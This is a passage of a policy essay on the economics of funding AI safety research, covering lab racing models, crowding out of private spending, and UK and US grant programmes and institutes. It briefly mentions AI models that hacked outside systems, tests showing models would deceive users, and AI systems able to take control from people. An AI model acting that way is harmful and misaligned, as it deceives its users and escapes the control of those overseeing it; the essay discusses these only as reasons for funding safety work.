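Most of that jump comes from the externality. Each lab counts only half of the danger it creates when there are two labs, a third when there are three and a quarter when there are four. The reward for speed hardly changes. By Gan's formulas, a month's head start is worth 2.5 percent of a lab's stake with two labs, 2.75 percent with three and about 2.7 percent with four.

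This depends on Gan's assumption that, at a given pace, the industry's total danger is the same however many labs there are, so each lab's own system accounts for less of it as labs are added. Gan also tests the opposite assumption, that every lab adds a fixed amount of danger. The racing hurdle then hardly changes (7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three and 8.0 for four), and a lab may even slow down a little when another joins. Total risk still rises with every lab added, up to the five Gan tested, because there are more systems that could fail.

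In both versions, a new lab is equal to the existing ones and has its own full supply of computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed supply among more firms. Most real newcomers start behind and may never catch up. In Gan's contest, a lab that arrived a year after two evenly matched leaders would still win the commercial prize about 17 percent of the time, but that figure depends on how much a head start matters, which nobody has measured.

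### What if labs published their capability findings?

In Gan's model, publishing all capability findings immediately slows labs to the pace of the common rule. It would also stop the number of labs from affecting each lab's decision to delay. A lab would accept a month of delay whenever that reduced the hazard by more than the monthly discount rate.

If labs shared their capability research to avoid racing each other, a newcomer could combine the shared findings with private ones of its own and get ahead of the labs that were still publishing. Opening up capability research therefore removes the race only among labs that keep publishing, and it makes the race easier for everyone else to join.

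Published safety findings give outsiders much less help in joining the race, because a newcomer that reads them learns mostly how to be careful.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make developers wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two established firms, each of which can release a new technology now or test it privately and decide later. Releasing it shows everyone whether it is safe. If the two firms' systems are similar, the firm that waits learns about its own system from its rival's experience, without releasing it. Each firm also has a reason to go first, because the first to release keeps more than half of the market.

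The table applies the paper's formulas to an invented case. The two systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, and the chance that they are unsafe is 28 percent. A safe system earns a monopolist 1 in each of two periods, and an unsafe one costs the industry 4 in liability in the period when firms release it.

| Expected profit | Tests catch 75% of unsafe systems; first firm keeps 60% of the market | Tests catch all unsafe systems; first firm keeps 90% of the market |
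|---|---|---|
| Both release now | 0.16 each | 0.16 each |
| Both wait | 0.12 each | 0.36 each |
| One releases now | 0.03 for that firm, 0.29 for the one that waits | 0.25 for that firm, 0.07 for the one that waits |

With the weaker tests, each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. So both wait, although each would earn more if both released their systems now. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, where "entry" means an early release by an existing firm.

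If tests are perfect, the firms learn nothing from an early release that they could not learn privately, and both would do best to wait. But a firm that expects its rival to release early will do the same, because it then gets 0.16 by releasing and only 0.07 by waiting. Choi and colleagues describe this as a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. The race is more likely when the first firm to release keeps more of the market and when the two systems are more alike.

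Insufficient entry reduces the firms' profits, but it doesn't necessarily hurt everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that when a disaster would do great harm to society, neither firm should usually release early. They also assume that a firm can stop the damage by withdrawing an unsafe system, which may not be true of the worst failures. So free-riding on a rival's experience may be useful because it delays releases. A late entrant can similarly learn from the incumbents' accidents before it releases anything.

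Public research on testing could make waiting more attractive, and better tests help most when a head start isn't worth much. If the tests in the left-hand column caught every unsafe system, two firms that waited would earn 0.36 each, and neither would want to release early. In the right-hand column, the tests are already perfect, but the firms may still race because the reward for being first is so large.

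### Five developers, then eight

A simple calculation shows how the benefits and costs of entry compare. Suppose three incumbents each have a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, and two less careful entrants each have a 10 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the five causes a disaster is

1 − 0.98³ × 0.90² = 23.8%

Public safety research then cuts each entrant's risk to 4 percent, and the lower cost of safety attracts more entrants:

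| Developers | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Three incumbents at 2% | 5.9% |
| Three incumbents, two entrants at 10% | 23.8% |
| Three incumbents, two entrants at 4% | 13.3% |
| Three incumbents, five entrants at 4% | 23.3% |

Three extra entrants would cancel almost all of the reduction in risk, and a fourth would raise the risk to 26.3 percent, higher than before the research. The net effect on risk therefore depends largely on whether free safety methods would attract that many companies.

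Withholding government funding for safety research probably wouldn't keep new entrants out. The main cost of entry is computing power, and that cost falls whether or not governments fund the research. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million in computing power to train in 2020, and within two years the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND Corporation report, describes how a capability becomes cheaper to copy once somebody has demonstrated it, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring. Since many entrants would arrive anyway, research that makes them safer is a clear gain.

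Free safety methods save nothing for a company that would have skipped safety work, so they can attract new companies only where the law or customers require it. But entrants to those markets have to meet the standard. The worst case would be a weak standard that a company could meet by running a few free tests, which would make entry easier without making the entrant much safer.

The risk also depends on how many entrants use the research. If only one of the two original entrants has the skill and motivation to use it, the risk falls to 18.7 percent instead of 13.3 percent. A government could lower the risk further by paying for training and technical support as well as research, or by requiring newcomers to meet the same standard as incumbents once their models are equally capable. That requirement would also remove the advantage that Jagadeesan and colleagues describe.

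Incumbents might respond to new competition by taking more risks. In the example, this would cancel the benefit of making the two entrants safer only if each incumbent's risk tripled, from 2 percent to about 6 percent. Gan's results suggest that a strong new rival could make incumbents take much more risk. A company several years behind the frontier would probably have very little effect on them, and its own models may not yet be capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

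The calculation also assumes that disasters are independent. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that more competition would keep the US industry from becoming a digital monoculture and make the country more resilient to shocks. If everyone depended on one company's model, a single flaw could affect them all. Free public methods might weaken this benefit, because eight developers using the same tests would all miss whatever the tests missed. Funders can reduce that danger by paying several groups to develop tests independently, even if some of the work overlaps.

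Making each developer safer may not be enough if the number of developers keeps growing. Sytsma argues that export controls and similar barriers only buy time, which governments should use to develop defences further downstream. These defences would control the other things a person needs to turn an AI capability into harm, which may stay scarce even after the models are widely available. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders to help prevent a biological attack. Research that improves this screening protects people from misuse of any developer's model, even if that developer doesn't use safety research.

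## Does public money add to private safety research or replace it?

A public grant for good safety research adds nothing if a company or a charity would have paid for the same work. Economists call the research that happens only because of a grant the grant's additionality. Public money can reduce the amount of research done privately (crowding out) or increase it (crowding in).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would spend 20 on safety research this year, and a government gives a university 10 for related work:

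| What the company does | Company | University | Total | Research added by the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 20 | 0 | 20 | |
| Carries on as planned | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Drops work that the university now does | 14 | 10 | 24 | 4 |
| Builds on the university's findings | 24 | 10 | 34 | 14 |

Suppose a government spends 10 on safety research and a company responds by cutting its own safety spending by 6. Total spending on safety research rises by only 4, so taxpayers pay 2.5 for each extra 1 of research. The company may spend the 6 it saved on making its models more capable.

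Comparing total spending with the previous year's can easily hide the private money that a grant replaces. Suppose a company spent 20 on safety research last year and would have spent 26 this year, but stays at 20 because it receives a grant of 10. Total spending rises from 20 to 30, so the grant seems to have added 10. Without the grant, the total would have been 26, so the grant added only 4.

### How companies respond to a grant

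David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, describe a firm that ranks its possible projects by expected return and funds them in order until the next one would earn less than the cost of the money. If a grant pays for a project near the top of the list, which the firm would have done anyway, the firm can keep its own money. But if publicly funded research produces a new technique, projects further down the list become worthwhile and the firm spends more. For example, a university might find a reliable sign that a model is being deceptive, and companies might then pay to build monitors that look for it.

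Public money can also discourage research by firms that don't receive it, if they expect a subsidised rival to get the same results first. And it can raise researchers' pay, which makes everyone's research more expensive.

Officials may find it hard to avoid funding projects that firms would have been glad to fund. David and colleagues warn that pressure to show successes pushes agencies towards such projects. A tax credit has a similar weakness, because it lets firms choose the projects, and they tend to favour those that pay off soonest.

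A simple model shows why the most promising projects may be the wrong ones to fund. Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, in *Innovation Policy and Inventors’ Productivity*, consider a researcher who can take a safe project worth w or a risky one. The risky project costs c, succeeds with probability p and is then worth V to the researcher. With a grant of G for trying, the risky project is the better choice if

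p ≥ (w + c − G)/V

Suppose w and c are both 1 and V is 10. Without a grant, researchers take on risky projects only if they have at least a 20 percent chance of success. A grant of 1 lowers the threshold to 10 percent, so it adds projects with a 10 to 20 percent chance. A project with a 50 percent chance would look much better to a grant committee, but it would have gone ahead anyway. In this example, a funder that wants to support research that wouldn't otherwise happen has to accept that most of those projects will fail.

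### Evidence from other fields

David and colleagues reviewed 33 sets of results on whether public research money replaces private money. Eleven found that, on balance, it did. These were nine of the 19 studies of firms or smaller units and only two of the 14 studies of whole industries or countries.

Part of this difference may be real, since a study of one firm misses the benefits that spill over to others. But industry totals can also mislead, because a promising field attracts public and private money at the same time, and higher pay raises both totals even if nobody does more research. David and colleagues did not think that counting results could settle the question. Later studies have more often found that subsidies stimulate private research.

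Better studies also account for how governments choose whom to fund, since winners would probably have done better than losers even without the money. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy’s Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, did this with data on more than 4,500 small energy firms that applied for US government research grants between 1995 and 2013. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing where the cutoff would fall. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should have been similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant.

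Firms that won a first grant of up to $150,000 later employed about 19 percent more people than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, rose by about 250 percent. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an early version of this research, estimated that a grant raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent, so public money was attracting private money.

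The grant money seems to have mattered more than the official approval that came with it. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found stronger effects at firms that had trouble raising money. *The effects of R&D grants* (Santoleri et al.) found that European firms that received a seal of quality but no money did not improve.

A second grant of up to $1 million did much less, with no measurable effect on jobs or revenue. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's NBER summary of this research, reports that almost 40 percent of first-round winners never applied for the second grant, and that these were disproportionately firms with venture capital. Among larger firms that won many awards, the grants seemed to crowd out private investment. Results also differ between countries. *The causal effects of R&D grants* notes that a study of a similarly designed Italian programme found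 no effect.

The leading AI companies can raise money easily, so they look more like the repeat winners than the start-ups. A grant to one of them for work on its own models would probably replace some of its own spending. A university group or small non-profit that can't afford enough computing power is much more like the firms that Howell's first grants helped.

Medical research is a better guide to grants for work done outside companies. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scores grant applications and funds the best until the money runs out. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) looked at applications close to this cutoff, where success is partly luck. Some research areas had more of these applications funded than expected, so they received extra money. The paper compared how many patents companies filed in areas that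 received more or less of this extra money.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding produced 2.7 more company patents. That figure is net of crowding out, because it includes patents in related areas that did not build directly on NIH research. Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address, so a funder that counted only the intended results would have missed much of the benefit. Grants also influence patents mostly indirectly. SSTI, a US non-profit that follows innovation policy, describes an analysis of 365,380 NIH grants in which 8.4 percent led directly to patents, while about 31 percent produced research that private patents cited.

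Public funding can take years to increase private research. In a study of the US drug industry by Andrew Toole, which David and colleagues include in their review, a 1 percent increase in the stock of public basic research led to about half a percent more private research, but only after six to eight years. A similar delay in AI safety would be a serious problem, since companies would release several generations of models before responding. The delay might be shorter in AI because researchers can test many ideas in software, without clinical trials.

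Defence research offers another test, because military budgets often change for reasons that have little to do with commercial prospects. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) used predicted changes in defence research to study industries in rich countries and individual firms in France. It found crowding in, with a 10 percent increase in government-funded research leading to an increase of about 5 percent in privately funded research. But defence ministries also buy the resulting products, which gives firms a reason to invest that AI safety grants don't usually provide.

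Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), traced how the US economy responded to large changes in government research budgets after the Second World War. They estimated that non-defence research returned well over 100 percent through higher business productivity. This is good evidence that public research has been worth its cost, but it does not show how much research companies added or dropped in response.

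### More research or higher pay?

Salaries make up most research spending, and a country can't train many more scientists in a year or two. Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) used US survey data to show that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence-related jobs such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a commentary on the study, notes that civil and mining engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise. That makes it more likely that government spending caused the other raises.

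Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. In the example at the start, suppose the company still spends 20 and the university spends its 10, but researchers' pay rises by 20 percent. The total of 30 then buys only as much research as 25 did before, so the grant has added 5 rather than 10. However, an earlier version of the study by Moretti and colleagues found that the extra private spending mostly reflected more research staff, not just higher pay.

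How much this matters depends on how quickly new people enter the field. If companies employ nearly all the researchers to begin with, the share of a government's hires who are new to the field is about

ε/(ε + η)

When pay rises by 1 percent, the number of researchers grows by ε percent and companies cut their own hiring by η percent. If ε is 0.5 and η is 1, a government that hires 30 safety researchers adds 10 to the field and takes 20 from companies. If training programmes raised ε to 2, the same hiring would add 20 and take 10.

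Rich companies may hardly reduce their own safety hiring. More of the government's hires would then be new to the field, but pay would have to rise further to attract them. Higher pay would hurt universities and charities most, because they can't match the companies' offers.

Nobody seems to have measured ε, the elasticity of the supply of researchers, for AI safety. It is probably low over one year and higher over five, since graduate students can choose the subject and other machine learning researchers can switch to it with some difficulty. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2001), Romer argued that the United States had subsidised firms' demand for scientists without making sure that universities would train more of them. A government could avoid that mistake by funding doctoral places in AI safety alongside its research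 grants.

The effect also depends on what the new recruits would otherwise have done. If a grant draws someone away from capability research, it adds a safety researcher and may slow capability progress very slightly. If it draws someone away from a company's safety team, the number of safety researchers doesn't change, but that person may now study a problem the company had no reason to fund, and may publish the results.

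A study of 22 US universities by Howell and others suggests that the source of funding can have a large effect on how much research becomes public. According to the NBER summary, researchers who lost federal funding and relied more on private money published less, especially basic and highly cited work, and became twice as likely to be named as an inventor on a patent. Private funders more often kept the results for themselves. So a government grant could add to the safety knowledge that everyone can use, even if it added no researchers.

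### What happened when governments supported AI research

Liu and colleagues offer the closest evidence on AI itself. They collected 188 national policies to support AI from 42 countries and examined AI patents filed between 2006 and 2019. They compared inventors in countries that had introduced their first policy with inventors in countries that had not yet introduced one.

After a policy began, inventors filed an estimated 9.1 percent fewer AI patents than they would have without it. Weighted by citations, the shortfall was 37.6 percent. Output still grew in countries with policies, but more slowly than elsewhere. The patents also became more original, with 18.8 percent fewer close matches among the previous year's filings. More original patents took longer to develop and were more likely to receive no citations, but also more likely to be among the most cited. This fits the model in which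 grants move researchers from safe projects to risky ones.

These results don't show that grants for AI safety would reduce output. The policies included national strategies, regulation and computing infrastructure as well as grants, and little safety research results in patents. Five or ten years may also be too short to judge research that is meant to be risky.

The findings on how well governments choose what to fund are more directly useful. US patents with government support were more likely than others to be in the most cited 10 percent and 5 percent, but no more likely to be in the top 1 percent. The government's record got worse after its first major AI programme began in 2011. Officials seem able to recognise good work but not the very best. This may be partly because the very best researchers easily find other backers, in which case public money would have added little.

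Governments can reduce the problem by letting researchers propose ideas that officials haven't thought of. In 2018, the US Air Force began running open competitions, in which small firms could propose their own ideas, alongside its usual competitions on narrowly defined topics. According to the NBER summary, winning an open competition increased a firm's patenting, its chance of raising venture capital and the military's adoption of its technology, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on any of these.

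A funder could steer AI safety researchers towards a neglected problem, such as harm from several AI systems interacting, by naming the problem and letting applicants choose their methods.

### Resolution and the competition for safety researchers

A government that funds AI safety competes for researchers with some of the richest employers in the world. Liu and colleagues mention reports that in 2025 Meta offered individual AI researchers packages worth $100 million and even $200 million. Those offers were for a handful of people and not specifically for safety work, but many safety researchers have skills that capability teams also want.

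Philanthropists are now bidding for researchers too. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported in July that Coefficient Giving, a US philanthropic funder, had committed $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit set up in June to do alignment research. It was the funder's largest grant for technical AI safety. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was previously chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute.

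Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million of the grant is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. The hiring condition suggests that Coefficient Giving sees a shortage of suitable people as a real limit. Resolution pays well above what universities and non-profits usually offer, though it won't match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder often encourages the groups it supports to budget for higher salaries so they can compete for talent.

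Private giving on this scale changes what a public grant adds. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Alignment Project, a research fund the UK institute set up, has £27 million in total. Resolution's grant alone is more than four times as large. That grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, and Resolution expects that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock market listing may soon bring much more money. If a government takes a year to fund a project that a philanthropist would have backed within two months, it adds very little.

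Public funds can also attract private money. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the project's total funding (*Advancing independent research on AI alignment*). Whether the public fund attracted new money depends on what OpenAI would otherwise have done with the $7.5 million. If OpenAI would have given outside researchers the same amount anyway, the fund changed only who chose the projects. That may still be an improvement, since a company has reasons to avoid research that would embarrass it.

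Governments have some advantages that don't depend on salaries. A public institute can give researchers access to classified information about threats, and some researchers would rather not work for a company competing to build advanced AI. Grants for computing power also push salaries up less than grants for staff do, although safety researchers may then have to compete with companies for chips.

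### Would companies and governments have acted later anyway?

Crowding out can also happen over time. Companies and governments do more about safety when they see AI systems go wrong. Some people in AI safety argue that research which prevents visible failures therefore also removes the warnings that would have prompted others to act. By this argument, a grant could pay for work that no company would have funded this year and still add little in the long run.

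A grant could partly replace other safety work by preventing the incidents that prompt it. Suppose that there would be 40 visible incidents a year without any safety work, and that each unit of work prevents two of them. Each remaining incident leads companies and governments to do half a unit of safety work. Without a grant, they settle at 10 units of work, with 20 incidents a year. If a grant then pays for another 10 units, incidents fall to 10, and companies and governments do only 5 units. The total rises from 10 units to 15, so half of the grant has replaced work that others would have done.

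If each incident prompted three times as much work, the grant would add only 2.5 units. But in this example it would always add something, because if others cut back by the full amount of the grant, incidents would return to their old level and so would the pressure to prevent them.

Real reactions to incidents may be less gradual. One severe but contained incident might lead to a treaty or a strict law even if many small ones would not, so research that prevented it could do more harm than good. This is why some people who make the objection hope for such warnings.

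Relying on a severe incident to serve as a warning is risky because nobody can be sure it would be contained. This approach also works only while AI systems are too weak to take control from people. After that, a failure may be a catastrophe rather than a warning, so the methods to prevent it must already exist. Research takes time, and a government that waited for a clear warning before funding it might get the results too late. Warnings also don't reliably produce strong rules. The White House accord, for example, has no penalties, even though it came after OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems.

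Safety tests can show, before a model has hurt anyone, that it would deceive its users or could help with an attack. The published results give governments a reason to act, so this kind of research could draw in more public and private effort.

The objection is strongest against work that makes current products fail less often, such as better refusal training. Companies already have commercial reasons to do that work, and stronger ones after an embarrassing incident. The objection applies much less to long-shot alignment research and to research on how countries could verify compliance with an AI treaty. Such research has little effect on how today's models behave, so it neither hides warnings nor saves companies much work. Monitoring is harder to judge. It may prevent small incidents that would have served as warnings, but it also detects attempts at misbehaviour that would otherwise go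 unnoticed, and a funder could require grant recipients to publish what they find.

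## What have governments funded so far, and what has it produced?

Governments fund AI safety research by giving grants to outside researchers and employing their own. They publish a good deal about how much they spend and who receives it, but much less about what the research achieves.

### Grants to outside researchers

The main civilian grant programmes in the UK and the US are:

| Programme | Sum | Start | Recipients | Latest status |
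|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | £27 million, partly private | July 2025 | 60 projects in eight countries | Closed to applications |
| AISI Systemic Safety Grants | Up to £200,000 each | 2024 | 20 projects | In progress when AISI last reported |
| AISI Challenge Fund | £5 million | March 2025 | Universities and non-profits | Grants of £50,000 to £200,000 |
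| Safeguarded AI, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | £59 million | 2024 | Mostly university teams | Some projects closed, cybersecurity funding open |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, run by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) | $10.9 million in the first year, partly private | 2023 | 11 projects in the first year | Call archived |

The four UK programmes add up to at most £95 million over several years. The £15 million that launched the Alignment Project was a lot for the field at the time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and its grant to Resolution alone is larger than all four UK programmes combined.

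The programmes also fund different kinds of work. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, the systemic grants aim to protect the hospitals, financial markets and transport networks that use AI. That research can reduce harm even if no developer changes its models. The Challenge Fund (total reported in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*) supports work on problems such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

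DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded related work earlier. Its Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021. Another programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, supported open-source tools for attacking and defending machine learning systems. Both began before today's large language models and dealt mostly with other systems, such as image classifiers.

Figures for other countries are less complete. Canada launched an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Singapore set up a S$50 million Digital Trust Centre in 2022 and made it the country's AI safety institute in 2024. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models. Japan and China also have safety institutes, but there seem to be no comparable totals for their research funding.

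### The Alignment Project, from call to award

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The AI Security Institute says it first judged every application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Those applicants then worked with the institute on their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects, about 7 percent of applications, received an average of roughly £450,000 each.

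Three of the winners show how broad the programme is:

- **LawZero**, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is designing a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to make deception and hidden goals less likely.
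- **Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues** are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. One question is what an AI system should remember or deliberately forget, since designers can control a machine's memory in ways that have no human equivalent.
- **Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli** are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. With current optimisers it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on. Their optimiser follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards safer solutions.

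LawZero's project is on safety by design, one of the areas the leading companies have neglected. The other two projects are also not closely related to product work. A company might fund a better optimiser for commercial reasons, but it would probably care more about speed and performance than about whether it made a model's aims easier to predict. Judging by these examples, the programme has chosen research that companies were unlikely to do themselves.

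It is too early to say whether the research works. The institute announced the awards in February 2026, so the projects have had less than a year to produce results. There seems to be no published evaluation of those results, and no public evidence yet that a developer has adopted a method from the projects.

The institute could estimate how much its grants added by finding out what happened to the 41 shortlisted applicants it turned down. If most of them gave up the research, the grants probably added a good deal, but if most found money elsewhere and did the same research, the winners might have managed without public money too. The institute could also compare the later work of applicants just above and just below the cutoff, as Howell did for energy grants. With so few applicants, though, the comparison would detect only large effects.

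In February, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said that a second round of the programme would open in the summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who turned down other work to prepare for the second round have lost time, and good ones may be less willing to wait for the next.

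### The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The NSF's programme is older, so more of its results should be visible by now. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (NSF, 2023) invited proposals in February 2023, with deadlines that May and in January 2024. When NSF announced the first awards, it said the aim was foundational research leading to safe and resilient systems, including autonomous and generative AI.

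The first year's $10.9 million went to 11 projects, according to the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, a robotics group whose researchers were among the winners. That is about $1 million a project, compared with roughly $600,000 in the Alignment Project. Larger grants let a group hire doctoral students for several years, but they also make the programme's success depend on fewer ideas.

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF to pass on to researchers. This let a philanthropist use the NSF's reviewers and university links, and it could have encouraged the NSF to take up a subject it might otherwise have left alone. Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of what the 11 projects found or whether companies used the findings. The NSF has archived the call for proposals.

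University researchers normally publish such work in papers, and a developer might read one, change its training process and never say so. A lack of evidence that developers adopted a finding is therefore only weak evidence that they didn't. A funder could reduce this problem by asking developers, a few years after each award, which findings they had tried and why they had rejected the others.

### Safeguarded AI

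ARIA funds ambitious research with a high risk of failure. Its Safeguarded AI programme began with the idea that people could prove mathematically that an AI system would behave safely in a particular setting. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the pieces that such a proof needs:

1. A world model describes how the setting works.
2. A specification states what must or must not happen there, with probabilities where nothing is certain.
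3. A controller, which may be a neural network, chooses the actions.
4. A proof certificate shows that the controller, acting in the world as modelled, meets the specification. A computer can check the certificate efficiently even if finding it was hard.

A certificate might show that a controller would almost never let the voltage on a power grid leave a safe range. That guarantee depends on how accurately the grid is modeled. If the model leaves out a kind of equipment failure, the proof is still mathematically correct but does not cover what happens when that equipment fails.

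ARIA asked one set of teams to create the mathematical languages for writing all this down, and wanted them to produce a single definition about as long as a dissertation. Much of the work uses category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. It is hard to think of a company that would have paid for this work, so most of it probably would not have happened without government funding. Such theory is also a long way from use in a commercial AI system.

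ARIA lists at least 11 of these theory projects as active and at least seven as closed, which could mean that they finished as planned or ended early. The programme now aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical computer systems and the machines those systems control, and ARIA is accepting applications for cybersecurity work. Success would protect the public partly by making these systems harder to attack, whatever AI developers do. It would not solve the problem of an advanced AI system with harmful aims in settings that nobody can model well.

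No evaluation of Safeguarded AI seems to exist either. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) estimates that each £1 of public research and development spending produces £8 of net benefits in the long run. This is an average across all such spending, so it doesn't show whether the programme's £59 million was well spent.

### In-house institutes

The UK's AISI has a larger annual budget than any of the UK grant programmes has in total. It received £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year, and DSIT planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 to maintain its current operations. That plan made no allowance for inflation, so the budget would have shrunk in real terms while the field was growing quickly. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. If the institute spread that evenly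 over the three financial years from 2027/28, it would have £100 million a year.

In-house government staff can do some things that grantees can't, such as testing a model before release, using classified threat information and briefing ministers on the results the same week. They can also build tools that no single grantee would have a reason to maintain. The clearest case so far is Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, which other testing organisations have adopted.

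The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is much smaller. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and directed it more towards national security and foreign AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated CAISI's 2026 budget at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a government technology fund's $10 million loan, which is spread over two years.

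IFP estimated what CAISI would need to carry out everything that the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. It listed the tasks, worked out how many people each would take, and compared the results with staffing at similar organisations:

| Work | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running the tests | $13.7 million |
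| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Remaining costs, including computing power, contracts and support staff | About $32 million |
| Total | Up to $84 million |

A more limited version, with basic tests and standards, would cost $26 million. The estimates depend on how much work other agencies could share and how often CAISI would have to replace its tests. IFP assumes that many tests could run for years without major updates. Many public benchmarks have become too easy for models much sooner than that, so new tests could cost more than IFP expects.

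Very little of the $84 million would reach outside researchers, because IFP budgets contracts and grants at 10 percent of staff and overhead costs, or about $7 million. The money is therefore mainly for testing, standards and advice, so the figure is not an estimate of what a US safety research programme would cost.

More recent figures than the $15 million come from June 2026, when NIST presented a request to raise CAISI's regular budget from $11 million to $28 million (IFP says $27 million) in the 2027 financial year. The requested budget would cover IFP's limited version, or a third of the full one. Much of the increase is for rapid testing of frontier systems, testing Chinese models and comparing progress in the US and abroad. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

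Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee has approved a bill to put the centre into law and authorise funding for it. The bill would make the centre harder for a future administration to close, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

The centre has since changed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there have been asked to report informally to a White House office, raising concerns about the centre's independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

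Research that the government keeps to itself is less of a public good, because developers, new entrants and outside researchers can't build on it. It may still help officials decide what to do about a dangerous model, and there are good reasons to keep parts of it secret, such as instructions for an attack. But a bigger budget would do little for people outside government unless the centre started publishing again.

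### The AI Action Plan's call for safety research

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 went beyond testing and called for DARPA to lead a programme with CAISI and the NSF on interpretability, control of AI systems and robustness to hostile inputs. It also recommended hackathons in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems. The administration that issued the plan was otherwise keen to speed up AI.

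As IFP points out, the plan lists what agencies "should" do but doesn't legally bind them. It also came with no dedicated funding. CAISI had $15 million at the time. By IFP's costing, even a limited, $26 million version of the centre would not have the capacity to work with DARPA or run hackathons, and the full version could spare only a small team for both.

The 2027 request doesn't change this much, since most of the increase is for tests and assessments. DARPA and the NSF could still fund interpretability or control research from their own budgets, but there seems to be no public account of a joint programme on the scale the plan suggested, or of results from one. The call set out clear priorities, but more than a year later it has led to little visible research.

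### What limits grantees

**Access to models.** Grantees often need kinds of access that money can't buy directly. The Alignment Project can offer credits for cloud computing and for companies' application programming interfaces (APIs), which let researchers send prompts to a model and read its answers. This is enough to study how a model responds to pressure or unusual instructions. Interpretability researchers, however, need to see the model's internal workings, which a normal API doesn't expose. They can use open-weight models, but these are less capable than the best closed ones. AISI says it has priority access to top models, but a university funded through the Alignment Project won't necessarily get it.

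Projects vary a lot in how much computing power they need. The economists in the Alignment Project can do much of their work on paper. Silverstein and Ganguli have to train models at a meaningful scale, because an optimiser that works on a small model could fail on a large one. If a funder gives every project the same mix of cash and computing credits, some will have credits they can't use and others won't have enough.

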